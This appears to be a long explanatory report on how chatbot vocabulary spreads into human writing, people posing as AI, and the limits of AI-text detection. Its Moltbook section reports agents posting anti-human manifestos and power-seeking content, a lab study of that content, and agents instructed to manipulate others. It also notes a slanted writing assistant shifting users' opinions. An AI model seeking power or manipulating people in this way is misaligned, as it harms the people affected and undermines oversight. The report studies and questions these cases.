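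AI can't have started this change in style. Longer words began to spread around 2021, and the papers for CHI 2024, due in September 2023, were the first that authors could have written with ChatGPT. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI sped up an existing drift. Even that is hard to establish from the classifier, because the 2014 split fell in a quiet period and so doesn't show how well the same method would separate years of drift without AI. For speech, the evidence covers only individual words. Across all 3,535 words that Yakura and colleagues tracked in science and technology podcasts, the average speed-up was about 1% a year.

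Podcasters are also an unusual group. They talk for an audience, and those who discuss technology probably use chatbots more than most people. Anderson and colleagues chose them for that reason and would expect no noticeable change in rural sermons. The 44% for "delve" therefore applies to podcasters who discuss technology, and the 9% in the general sample is a better guess for podcasts as a whole. This matters less for oversight data, because people who rate chatbots for a living or write about technology online are probably at least as exposed to chatbots as those podcasters are.

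### Writers who avoid sounding like AI

Will Barnett, who leads recruitment at a San Francisco Bay Area start-up, says AI has changed how he writes. "It's trained me to be more like it," he says in Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. He now edits messages he wrote himself so that they sound less like AI. One anecdote proves little, but it shows how a person can absorb a style and then try to get rid of it.

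Sociolinguists call these two forces density and subjectivity. Density means that people repeat what they often hear, whatever they think of it. Subjectivity means that what a word signals about its user affects whether people use it. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, applies the distinction to AI. The picture game is an example of density, while dropping "delve" because it sounds like ChatGPT is an example of subjectivity, and of Hacking's looping effect in the strict sense. Lists of telltale words therefore go out of date. At CHI, 11 of 17 published marker words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only 6 were still at that level in 2026, and "delve" was back to 0.06 per 10,000 words.

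Less publicity may help explain why "significant" did not decline in abstracts as other words did. When Geng and Trotta counted citations, their own paper, which named "significant", had 11. The two papers that had drawn attention to words such as "intricate", "realm" and "pivotal" had 87 and 58.

Writers don't have to delete the telltale words by hand. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using four words associated with AI writing, it used them less but didn't stop entirely. Newer models also use "delve" less without being told to avoid it. When Yakura and colleagues had models revise abstracts, GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380, GPT-4 Turbo by 100 and GPT-4o by 40, while GPT-5 lowered them to about 0.7 times the original. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) suggests that models may also avoid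 "delve" when they recognise an academic context, and that "underscore" survives because it seems more acceptable in a paper. At CHI, "underscore" rose from 0.12 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 1.23 in 2026. Much of the decline of "delve" in print could therefore have happened without authors deliberately avoiding the word.

In the last six months of the podcast data, use of "delve" was below its synthetic control, an estimate of its use without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology, 30% in business and 35% in the general sample. If people had merely stopped hearing the word from chatbots, its use should have drifted back to the control level, not below it. GPT-5's mild avoidance of the word is a weak explanation, since other words that ChatGPT avoids did not decline in speech. Deliberate avoidance by speakers fits better. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which never became as notorious,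 stayed above their controls. The estimates are rough, because the interval for the general sample runs from 7% to 57% below and the synthetic control has to predict more than three years ahead.

People also avoid only some of the words associated with AI. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, people who were trying to make a model's drafts sound like their own writing removed every instance of "dive" and "endeavor", though each had appeared fewer than ten times in the drafts. But they often kept other AI-associated words, such as "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding", which each appeared about 20 to 50 times in the drafts and at most once in texts that people had written without a model.

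Mezeklieva tested what happens when people try to sound human while a model imitates their edits. She recruited 105 native English speakers and put them in 21 chains of five. The first person in each chain edited a news article of about 200 words by GPT-5.2 to make it sound more human, and each later person edited the previous person's version. The cover story was that a professor would judge the text. Each editor also saw two examples of the model's supposed current style. From the second round on, GPT-5.2 produced these examples by imitating the previous editor's changes, so edits that one person made to sound human were shown to the next as typical of AI.

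A chain would have stopped if two editors in a row had thought they made no improvement, but all 21 chains reached the end. Only five editors reported no improvement, and three of them had changed nothing. Four of the five were in the last two rounds, which may mean the task was getting harder. Because the editors judged their own success, the experiment shows that people kept finding things to change but doesn't show that a reader would have found the texts more human.

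The texts' vocabulary became less varied, losing about ten points each round on a scale that reflects how long a text runs before its words start to repeat. Sentence structure showed no such trend. Some editors added mistakes on purpose, and one explained that "AI's don't make simple typos like this", but the rise in errors was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Mezeklieva had expected that people might use rare or inventive words, as groups with their own slang do. But slang depends on a group agreeing on it, and these editors worked alone and had to produce a readable news article.

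No comparison group edited for another purpose, so the loss of variety may come from repeated editing under time pressure rather than the wish to sound human. In CHI papers, vocabulary became more varied over the same years that the use of "delve" rose and fell, so if their authors were trying to distinguish their writing from AI's, they weren't doing it by simplifying their vocabulary.

New human writing that a developer adds to a training set reflects both people's exposure to AI language and their efforts to avoid it. The balance depends on who wrote it and which signs of AI were well known that year.

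### Do judgements move with the words?

Someone can switch from saying "cup" to saying "mug" without changing an opinion. Anderson and colleagues worry that people could pick up moral and political leanings from AI the same way they pick up vocabulary, and Yakura and colleagues raise the possibility that ways of thinking might spread this way too, but neither study measured these effects.

There is evidence that AI changes the content of what people write while they are using it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomised trial that compared the meaning of essays by people with and without access to a language model. Heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster of their own, while people who only asked the model for advice, or used it like a search engine, wrote essays closer to the unaided ones. We would expect this if the model supplied the content as well as the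 words. The result doesn't show whether the heavy users would have argued differently the next day without the model.

More direct evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Jakesch and others, described by Kosch and colleagues, which gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they later reported, so a slanted model can influence opinions, at least for a while. But the assistant suggested text about the issue being debated, so the result doesn't show that people who absorb a chatbot's vocabulary also absorb its judgements.

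The picture game could be adapted to test whether people also pick up a chatbot's judgement. A chatbot would help people with a series of small decisions and consistently favour, say, the more cautious option, without arguing for it. The same people would later decide new cases alone. If they had become more cautious, they would have picked up the chatbot's judgement as they picked up the word "mug". For now, there is good evidence that contact with chatbots changes which words people choose, often without their noticing, but no comparable evidence that it changes their reasoning or values.

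## What data do people leave behind when they play an AI on purpose?

Few people notice when they pick up a chatbot's vocabulary, but some imitate chatbots on purpose, as a joke, a hoax or perhaps a job. Readers may then believe that a machine wrote the text. The effect on data depends on what the person wrote, whether anyone outside the conversation can obtain it, and how it is labeled.

### Chatbots with people behind them

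Your AI Slop Bores Me, a website that opened in March 2026, looks like a chatbot but passes every request to a random stranger. ("AI slop" is slang for low-quality AI content.) Its 17-year-old creator, Mihir Maroju, said it had more than 25 million visitors in about a month, according to NPR's *Millions of people are pretending to be AI chatbots*. Visitors choose the "human" tab to ask or the "larp as ai" tab to answer, where "larp" stands for live-action role play. Answers can be words or a quick drawing.

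Players had 60 seconds for each answer at first and 75 later. Each answer earned one or two credits to spend on questions, and nobody could save more than ten, so keen answerers eventually had to ask something (Daily Dot, 2026). Someone who types 40 words a minute can write at most 50 words in 75 seconds, and only without stopping to think. Many answers contain no text. Most of the requests that reached Gizmodo were for drawings of obscure anime subjects, and looking these up took half the allotted time.

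The written answers differ from a model's in content as well as length. For Aftermath's *Haha, Now I'm The AI*, Nicole Carpenter asked what to have for dinner, and a player answered that raw chicken is a great source of protein. The cartoonist Amy Kurzweil told NPR that she had asked a stranger what they were reading. The stranger named a romance novel and added that they had liked another one more. A commercial chatbot would normally warn against raw chicken, and it has no reading of its own to report. Some players do try to sound like an AI. In Tom's Guide's *Quitting ChatGPT?*, the reviewer enjoyed trying to sound "vaguely robotic" before the time ran out. But the OpenAssistant volunteers had written guidelines for the role, and these players have only a time limit and their own idea of how an AI sounds. These are reporters' anecdotes, and a proper comparison would need a large sample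 of answers.

ChatTJB has no such time limit. Tucker Bryant, a former Google employee, launched it in April 2026 and answered the questions himself. His billboard in San Francisco advertised a chat interface "powered by AI", with an asterisked note that AI stood for "average individual". By August, people had sent more than 100,000 prompts, peaking at over 5,000 an hour, and more than 10,000 people had applied to help answer them (Sataua, 2026, *Meet ChatTJB, the ‘AI’ chatbot with no AI*). Bryant told PC Gamer (*ChatTJB is a fake chatbot*) that he would rather have people wait than let just anyone reply, so he was starting with approved volunteers.

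Users may wait hours for a reply, and some ask sincere questions. One person, on the first night of a honeymoon, asked whether it was all right not to feel totally relaxed. Bryant says the project then began to change from satire into a place to talk to a well-meaning stranger. The replies are therefore more like an advice column than an imitation of ChatGPT.

Both sites make it fairly clear that people write the answers, so a complete record of an exchange would carry the right label, but a screenshot may not. Players share their favourite exchanges on X, where someone who doesn't know the game could take the answers for a chatbot's mistakes. None of the press coverage mentions a public archive or sale of the answers, which leaves screenshots as the main public trace. The words in a screenshot reach a text corpus only if someone extracts them.

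The Nashville comedian Ben Palmer deceived some of his users. From 2023 he ran fake AI sites with addresses close to the real ones, and people who arrived by mistake were writing to him. One user in China wanted an article on climate change and refused to believe that the site was a joke. Palmer gave in and asked the real ChatGPT to write the article, passed it on, and had AI translate it into Chinese. The user was right that ChatGPT had written the article, but Palmer had sent it.

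### A forum for AI agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and officially had no human members. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf without constant instructions. Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, and announcing the end of humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

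People could easily pose as agents on the forum. The security company Wiz found the forum's database exposed, including keys that let anyone post as any agent. *AI or human?*, by Desmarais, reports that Wiz also found about 17,000 human accounts controlling the 1.5 million registered agents. Peter Girnus, an American product manager, said on X that he had posed as an agent and written one of the forum's most popular posts, a manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans". He described himself as "a guy with a golden retriever who thought it would be funny". His own word is the only evidence for this, and someone who boasts of a hoax may not be reliable.

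Other people steered their agents without writing the posts. Researchers quoted in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* named "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" among the most prolific manipulators on Moltbook, and said these agents had instructions to act that way.

A Moltbook post could therefore have at least three origins. An agent might have written it with no prompting beyond its standing instructions. An owner might have told the agent what to post about and left the wording to the model. Or a person might have written every word and posted it under an agent's name.

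The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and judged their authorship "fundamentally ambiguous". In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) quotes this judgment as a challenge and tries to determine authorship from when accounts posted instead of what they wrote.

### Posting rhythm as a clue

An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook wakes up every four hours or more, reads the forum and decides whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular times, while a person who stepped in would disturb the rhythm. For each account he calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts:

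coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 hours. Its average gap is 4.2 hours and its coefficient of variation is about 0.1. Another account leaves gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 12 hours, 30 minutes and 8 hours. Its average gap is also 4.2 hours, but its coefficient is above 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, accounts above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed.

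Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify. Li's first version, published five days earlier, had reported 26.5%, 36.8% and 36.7%, and Desmarais's article uses those older figures. For the newer version, Li used only the times of posts, leaving out comments, extended the period from ten days to fourteen, and required five posts per account instead of three. If such choices can nearly halve the autonomous share, neither set of figures is a firm estimate.

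The measure is also biased by how the agents work. Suppose an agent checks the forum every four hours and posts with probability p each time, with nobody interfering. The gaps between its posts then have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its checks scores 0.71 and counts as mixed. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks.

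Interruptions make this worse. An agent that posts every four hours but once goes silent for 48 has a coefficient of variation of about 1.5 over 20 gaps, so it would count as human-influenced unless the analyst left out the long gap. Moltbook shut down for a long time after the security breach, which may help explain why Li found much higher autonomous shares when he looked at a few days at a time: 47.9% from February 3 to 6 and 39.3% from February 7 to 10.

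Regular posting does not prove that an agent acted alone. Li's autonomous accounts posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, although Moltbook's standard instructions were for agents to check in at most once every four hours. Many of these accounts must have been on a different schedule, and a person can set a script to post every two hours. Scripts could also post comments in bulk. Four accounts, probably under common control, wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's first dataset, almost all of them on February 5.

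Li didn't know for certain who was behind any of the accounts, so he used the shutdown as a test. When Moltbook came back on February 3, every agent needed new login credentials. He argues that accounts with an attentive owner would return first, and 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular rhythms. He compares this with 36.9% overall, which is close to the share in his first version. The contrast is weaker against the newer figure of 54.8%.

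Li also gives two incompatible accounts of what happened next. In one, regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice and log them in again. In the other, they resumed without help, before the people did. Either way, an owner who quickly renews a login is paying attention to the agent but isn't necessarily writing its posts.

Li's first version offered further support, since irregular accounts used more promotional language and were more often linked to Twitter accounts with no followers. Neither pattern appeared in the second version, which used more data but a cruder measure of content. Li takes this to mean that timing and content capture different kinds of human involvement, but it could also mean that timing does not capture human involvement very well.

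### Who started the famous posts, and how long did they last?

Li identified the first account to post about each of six themes that had made headlines. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing, and the first anti-human manifesto came from one with mixed timing. He could not classify the first accounts for the other two themes by timing. Li presents the absence of a clearly autonomous account among the six as evidence that people drove the viral stories. This is weak evidence, because only 15.3% of the accounts he classified were autonomous, and four picked at random from that group would all be non-autonomous about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

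The better evidence comes from after the shutdown, when anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06%. That is what one would expect if a few people had been keeping the theme going and then lost interest. However, posts about "my human", agents' phrase for their owners, also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes that theme to topics suggested to agents in Moltbook's instruction file. So a theme can evidently collapse even if it didn't depend on people to write it.

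He also measured how quickly threads faded, using the length of posts in words. He gives a half-life of 0.58 levels of reply for threads started by human-influenced accounts and 0.72 for threads started by autonomous accounts. In the first group, opening posts averaged 119 words, direct replies 65, and replies to those replies 16. In the second, the averages were 67, 68 and 38. If length halved every 0.72 levels, second-level replies in a thread that opened with 67 words would average about 10 words, not 38, so the half-life describes these threads poorly.

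People write short replies to long posts on any forum, and a 16-word reply can fully take up a human idea. To measure how long a person's influence lasted, Li would have needed to track the ideas, for instance by checking whether later replies still argued about the opening post's claim. The figures do show that conversations were shallow, since only 267 threads in this analysis reached a reply to a reply.

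There is also good evidence that software wrote a large part of Moltbook. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collected 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days and found that half of all posts with comments got their first within about 34 seconds. People rarely reply that fast on that scale. Both people and machines were certainly involved, but nobody has measured how much of the text people wrote. Li's 54.8% doesn't measure this, because it counts accounts instead of posts and includes owners who only prompted a model. The Network Contagion Research Institute's verdict still fits the evidence better than any of the percentages. *Lessons from Moltbook*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, likewise reports that there were few reliable ways to tell whether an account was an agent, a person or an impersonator.

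### Power-seeking posts, examined twice

The ambiguity affected a study by Propensity Labs, a group that tests models for dangerous tendencies. Its researchers had searched Moltbook's 1,000 most popular posts for power-seeking, meaning signs that agents wanted more influence or autonomy, and concluded that such behaviour brought disproportionate influence. After news spread that people had been posting too, the group re-examined the same posts in *Humans on Moltbook* to find out who had written them. The group judged that people had probably written about two thirds of the 1,000 posts, including 54 of the 93 that the first study had flagged as power-seeking.

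The researchers nevertheless kept part of their conclusion, reporting that AI was 1.43 times as likely as humans to produce power-seeking content. If AI wrote 39 of the flagged posts and about 333 of the 1,000 posts overall, then roughly 11.7% of AI posts were power-seeking, compared with 8.1% of human posts. Even if every label were correct, that difference would fall just short of conventional statistical significance for groups of this size (p is about 0.06).

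A language model's rating of each post's style, structure, "emotional authenticity" and specificity made up 70% of the score behind the labels. The other 30% came from simple statistics such as variety of vocabulary and sentence length. This is a weak way to identify authors on any site, and especially on Moltbook, where someone like Girnus would be trying to sound like an agent. A person who imitates an AI well gets the label "AI", and an agent may get the label "human" if its owner has told it to write casually.

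A second problem is that the theme of a post can affect its label. As evidence that AI wrote particular posts, Propensity Labs cite references to being an AI, jargon such as "Cognitive Cycles", and a message that suits "an AI collective". Posts about agents seizing power tend to have these features. If the labelling model used the same clues, its labels would link AI authorship to power-seeking even if people and agents sought power equally often.

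A few such errors would be enough to erase the difference. If 10 of the 39 flagged posts labeled "AI" came from people playing agents, the correct rates would be 9.0% for AI (29 of 323) and 9.5% for people (64 of 677).

Propensity Labs acknowledge that people could have posted AI-written text and that owners could have told their agents to seek power. They argue that authorship therefore matters less than patterns of behaviour, especially the finding that AI wrote 52% of the comments on power-seeking posts and under 40% of those on other posts. But that pattern compares AI with human authors, so it depends on knowing which is which. Their plan for the next study, to test single agents in settings where the researchers control all the factors, is more convincing.

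### Paid to be someone else

In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, Michael Geoffrey Asia (2025) describes a job that may have been another case of people playing an AI. He was labelling data in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company, when he took a second job as a "chat moderator" at New Media Services. The company gave him fake profiles, typically three to five at once, which he used for romantic and sexual conversations with paying strangers. He might be Jessica, a 24-year-old student from California, and Joe, a 30-year-old man from Florida, on the same day. He often took over colleagues' conversations and read back through them so that the users would not notice the change.

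The company paid the worker five cents per message, set a minimum length and required him to type at least 40 words a minute. It recorded every message and tracked how quickly he replied and how engaged users were. A non-disclosure agreement stopped him from telling his wife what he did at night.

All the characters he describes playing were human, and the suspicion that he was playing an AI was his own. Users sometimes asked if he was real or seemed to be testing him. When he later read about AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, he concluded that the company was "probably" using his conversations to train them. He also began to wonder whether users believed they had bought an AI girlfriend, which would have made him "the human pretending to be the machine pretending to be human". The preface to his account states as fact that he impersonated and trained AI companions,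 but in the account he presents both as suspicions and writes that the company never clarified the matter.

His clues also have more ordinary explanations. People on dating sites ask whether someone is real because they fear scams and bots. A company that pays by the message has to count messages, and one that runs a single profile with several workers needs software to hide the handovers. But a large archive of intimate conversation would be valuable to anyone building a companion chatbot, and the secrecy he describes would hide a sale. A contract, a data licence or a former manager could settle the question.

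The company also sometimes tested its workers to check that they weren't bots. Once, Asia panicked and defended the character instead, insisting that he was a real woman with real periods when he only had to show that he was human. The tests suggest that the company wanted people to write the messages. It may have been selling the messages as human training data, or it may just not have wanted workers to automate a job that paid five cents a message.

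If the company did sell the conversations, a label such as "human chat" would be correct in that a person wrote the messages, but misleading about almost everything else. The profile describes a student in California who is falling in love, but the writer is a married father in Nairobi working to a quota. A model trained on these messages would learn what Asia thought a lonely stranger wanted to hear from Jessica.

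### Human text mistaken for model behaviour

| Text | Who chose the words | Label it carries | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your AI Slop Bores Me, ChatTJB | People | "AI", as an open joke | The person who asked, and anyone who sees a screenshot |
| Palmer's fake sites | Palmer, or ChatGPT when he relayed it | "AI", meant to mislead | The person who asked, and Palmer's audience |
| Moltbook | Agents, people and scripts, in unknown proportions | AI agent | Anyone |
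| Asia's chats | Asia and his colleagues | The name of an invented person | The user, the company, and any buyer |

On Moltbook, people's jokes, adverts and hoaxes can pass as evidence of how models behave, because the site is public and very large, and every post has an agent's name on it. The usual worry about training data is the reverse, that model text passes as human. The other settings carry less risk of people's text being mistaken for a model's, because the text is private or the joke is obvious.

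Researchers began to use data from the Moltbook forum within days. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) presents the forum as a chance to see how agents behave where "no humans are present" to enforce norms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as the largest public AI-only society and finds that its members hardly adapt to one another. This may reflect how language models behave, but it could also reflect people promoting a cryptocurrency and scripts posting on a timer, since they wouldn't adapt either.

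Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, report that agents "spontaneously develop" governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. But as Brach and colleagues note, the same researchers found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people often prompted the agents to act. If an agent's owner asked it to start a religion, that religion is weak evidence of spontaneous behaviour, though it may still show something about how other agents respond to a religion once it exists.

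People who study AI risk have a particular reason to be cautious about posts that match their concerns, because someone who wants to impersonate a dangerous AI will draw on the same well-known concerns. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* calls the patterns on the forum troubling partly because they match long-standing safety concerns, though it also acknowledges the problem of attribution. The more closely a post matches what people already fear, the more likely it is to be popular, and the less its content alone shows about whether a model wrote it.

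Agents' logs would be better evidence than style or timing. Researchers could ask a sample of owners for these logs, and should be able to see in them what the owner asked for, what the model produced and whether the two match the post. Volunteers would not be typical, and hoaxers would be unlikely to take part, but even a few hundred verified posts would be enough to test Li's method and Propensity Labs' labels.

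There is no public evidence that answers from Your AI Slop Bores Me or ChatTJB, or Asia's conversations, have entered any model's training set. Moltbook text has, but only in an experiment. Brach and colleagues trained a copy of an existing model on their collection of Moltbook posts and comments to see how it would change, and training on a similar amount of Reddit text had a comparable effect on its truthfulness. They also published the collection, which contains 232,000 posts with their comments. They describe the forum's content as almost entirely the work of AI agents, though they note that critics dispute this. They removed spam and masked personal information, but could not remove posts that people had written as agents, because nobody knows which ones they are.

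## Can human and model text still be told apart?

Nobody knows which Moltbook posts were written by people and which by models, but the forum is an unusually hard case because some people there were pretending to be machines. In tests on English texts known to be written by people, the best detectors of late 2026 almost never mistake ordinary human prose for a model's. Their performance on what people write now is much harder to judge because verified human text from after 2022 is scarce.

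### How a detector gets its labels

A trained detector learns from examples marked "human" or "AI". Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, describe how developers usually obtain them:

1. Collect texts from before 2022, when so few people used language models that the date is enough to verify human authorship.
2. Have a model rewrite each text. In one common recipe, the model summarises a scientific abstract, writes a new abstract from the summary and checks the grammar.
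3. Train a classifier to label the originals "human" and the rewrites "AI".

Rewriting keeps the subject constant. If the human examples were physics abstracts and the AI examples were recipes, the classifier would learn to tell physics from recipes. With pairs on the same subject, it has to rely on wording and structure. Nobody has to label the texts by eye, because the date identifies the human examples and the developer's own prompt identifies the AI ones.

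The company behind Pangram, one of the strongest commercial detectors, trains it on millions of texts from dozens of domains. Ren and colleagues trained a much smaller model on single sentences from abstracts on arXiv, an online archive of research papers. They describe human and model sentences as almost perfectly separable, but some of their results are more modest. For example, a classifier trained on abstracts from 2010 recognised 85.9% of human sentences from that year.

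Such errors matter less in longer texts. If a classifier judged each sentence of a seven-sentence abstract and went with the majority, it would wrongly flag only about 1% of human abstracts, assuming its errors were independent. They probably aren't, since an author's habits affect the whole abstract, but longer texts still give a detector more evidence.

Developers have to keep renewing the AI examples. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Ren and colleagues had it rewrite 100 old abstracts. Pangram detected AI involvement in only 34% of the rewrites. Pangram's makers reported at the time that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text, and differences in prompts or text length might explain the gap. A new version in May did much better on the same abstracts, presumably because the company had added GPT-5.4's output to the training data. (People also disguise model text on purpose, which mainly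 lets more of it through and does not put human writers under suspicion.)

Developers can produce as much text as they like from a new model within days, but they have no comparable way to produce new human text.

### The limit on any detector

No detector could separate human from model text if the two had identical distributions. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions differ. For any set of texts, the share of human texts that fall in it may differ from the share of model texts that do, and TV is the largest such difference across all possible sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

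Let S be the set of texts that a detector labels human. H(S) is the share of human texts in S, which the detector gets right, and G(S) is the share of model texts in S, which it misses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's success rates on human and model text:

balanced accuracy = ½ H(S) + ½ (1 − G(S)) = ½ + ½ (H(S) − G(S))

Since the gap H(S) − G(S) cannot be larger than TV,

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

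The bound that Ren and colleagues prove applies to any method that uses only the text, but not to methods that also use other evidence, such as typing speed.

Suppose that a share s of human writing becomes identical to model text and the rest stays as it was. If H is the original distribution of human text and G is the distribution of model text, the new distribution of human text is (1 − s)H + sG. It differs from G by (1 − s)(H − G), so the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text falls to (1 − s) times its old value. If TV was 0.98, the best possible balanced accuracy was 99%. With s at 0.10, TV falls to 0.882 and the best possible balanced accuracy falls to 94.1%.

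A loss of five points sounds mild, but nearly all of it can fall on human writers. Suppose a detector used to get 99% of each kind of text right. It still catches 99% of model text. But it also flags 99% of the human texts that have become identical to model text, along with 1% of the others, so its false positive rate rises from 1% to 10.8%. Making the detector more cautious does not solve this. It must flag the merged human texts at the same rate as model text, which means that

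false positive rate ≥ s × detection rate

When s is 0.10, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 10% of model text.

Complete merging is an extreme case. A podcaster who has picked up "delve" still chooses most words as before, and a detector can use all of them. Relaying fits the formula better. If 10% of a supposedly human sample is text that people pasted from a chatbot, the sample is exactly the mixture described above, and a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of 10%. Verified human text is needed to determine whether people's writing has changed or the labels are wrong, because the rate alone is not enough.

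### Human writing changes without AI

A detector's human examples also go out of date for reasons unrelated to chatbots. To study this, Ren and colleagues trained detectors on human abstracts from 2010 and tested them on human abstracts up to 2020, as if language models had become popular after 2010. They used these earlier years because they lacked verified human text from after 2022. Since ChatGPT did not yet exist, any growth in false positives over the decade came from ordinary changes in science and scientific prose.

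The share of human sentences that the classifier correctly identified as human fell from 85.9% in 2010 to 73.4% in 2020. If a seven-sentence abstract were classified by a majority vote of its sentences, the share of human abstracts mislabelled as model-written would rise from about 1% to about 9%.

They also tested a popular method, published by Liang and others in 2024, that uses the frequencies of words and short phrases to estimate how much of a collection is AI-written, without judging individual texts. After training on abstracts from 2010, it classed 2.3% of sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of sentences from 2020 as AI-written, although the true figure was practically zero in both years. Many studies of AI use rely on this method. A study that trains on text from 2021 and examines text from 2024 covers a much shorter period, so its error should be smaller, unless writing has begun to change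 faster. It may have, since Kosch and colleagues found much more change in CHI papers between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 than around 2014.

One possible explanation is that today's models learned from recent text and gave the 2010 abstracts more modern wording when they rewrote them. A detector trained on these pairs could then treat modern wording as a sign of AI, even if human writing has not become more like a model's in any deep sense.

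Ren and colleagues' remedy is to train the detector on the new, unlabelled texts it has to judge. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 abstracts, of which a model wrote 300, and nobody knows which. The developer generates some more abstracts with a current model, then trains the detector to flag all of these while flagging as few of the 1,000 submissions as possible. If the 300 resemble the generated abstracts, the detector has to flag them too. A detector that flags 320 submissions would then be flagging 20 human abstracts, so minimising the number of flags removes the false positives without anyone having to identify which abstracts are human.

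The software isn't given the correct number, 300, so it alternates between estimating the AI share and retraining the classifier. With this method, the classifier recognised almost the same share of human sentences in 2020 (89.8%) as in 2010 (90.2%). A version also trained on the labelled human abstracts from 2010 started slightly higher, at 91.1%, but fell to 85.9%, perhaps because those abstracts had become a poor guide to human prose.

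The adapted detector was worse at catching model text than the conventional one, and Ren and colleagues suspect that a detector needs some labelled human writing to do well at both tasks. More importantly, the method assumes that human and model text can still be told apart. If some people now write exactly like a model, any rule that flags all known AI text will also flag their writing. Adaptation can update a detector for changes in how people write, but it cannot distinguish these people's writing from a model's.

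Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the detection method. When Ren and colleagues trained detectors on abstracts from 2020 and applied them to later ones, the conventional detectors showed an increase in AI use more than three times as large as the adapted detector's. The true figure is unknown, but Pangram's estimate for 2025 was close to the adapted detector's, which suggests that a detector trained on enough varied text can handle the drift so far.

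### Non-native writers and older detectors

Detectors can also mistake human prose for model text because English is not the writer's first language. In 2023 Liang and others found that detectors flagged non-native writers more often than native ones, but the two groups may also have differed in topic and purpose. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing non-native authors' manuscripts before and after a native speaker edited each one, so the author and content stayed the same while the wording changed. The manuscripts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers.

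They ran 13 publicly available detectors, from 2019 to 2025, on both versions. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human, the false positive rates before editing ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Five of the detectors show the range:

| Detector | What it uses | False positives before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | How predictable each word is to a language model | 100.0% | 100.0% |
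| RoBERTa | A classifier trained on labelled text | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| LastDE+ | Patterns in word probabilities | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | A classifier trained on labelled text | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | A comparison of two language models' predictions | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A detector that flags every manuscript is useless for this purpose, though a badly set threshold may be part of the problem. Park and colleagues used the detectors as published, without adjusting them for academic prose, which is easy to predict because it is full of stock phrases. A detector with a low false positive rate can still miss model text. Binoculars flagged almost nobody, but Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, cite a test in which it could hardly recognise text by Claude. Given one text by Claude and one by a human, it would have rated Claude's as more likely to be machine-written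 about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For several other models the figure was at least 88%.

Editing by people can change how a detector classifies a text. Human editors made the manuscripts score as less AI-like on MAGE and more AI-like on LastDE+. The more the editors changed, the further the scores of several detectors moved. Company policy allowed editors to use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors but forbade AI rewriting, which was uncommon before ChatGPT anyway.

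Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, so their results do not show that non-native writers suffer more false positives. The 13 detectors they tested include neither Pangram nor any current general-purpose model, so the results do not cover the strongest detectors now in use. Among those tested, newer detectors were not always better. LastDE+, released in 2025, wrongly flagged a fifth of the unedited manuscripts, while Binoculars, which is a year older, did better.

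### General-purpose models as detectors

Anyone can now use a leading general-purpose model as a detector by asking it who wrote a text. The model needs no special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested 72 models this way in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. Each model saw one document at a time, without web access or writing samples for comparison, and estimated from 0 to 1 how much of the prose AI had produced. The researchers counted scores of 0.5 or more as AI. The models also estimated, as a separate question, who had supplied the ideas.

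Language models have quickly become better at telling human and model text apart. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. On the full collection of 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the texts that a model had written entirely, the same share as Pangram 4.1.

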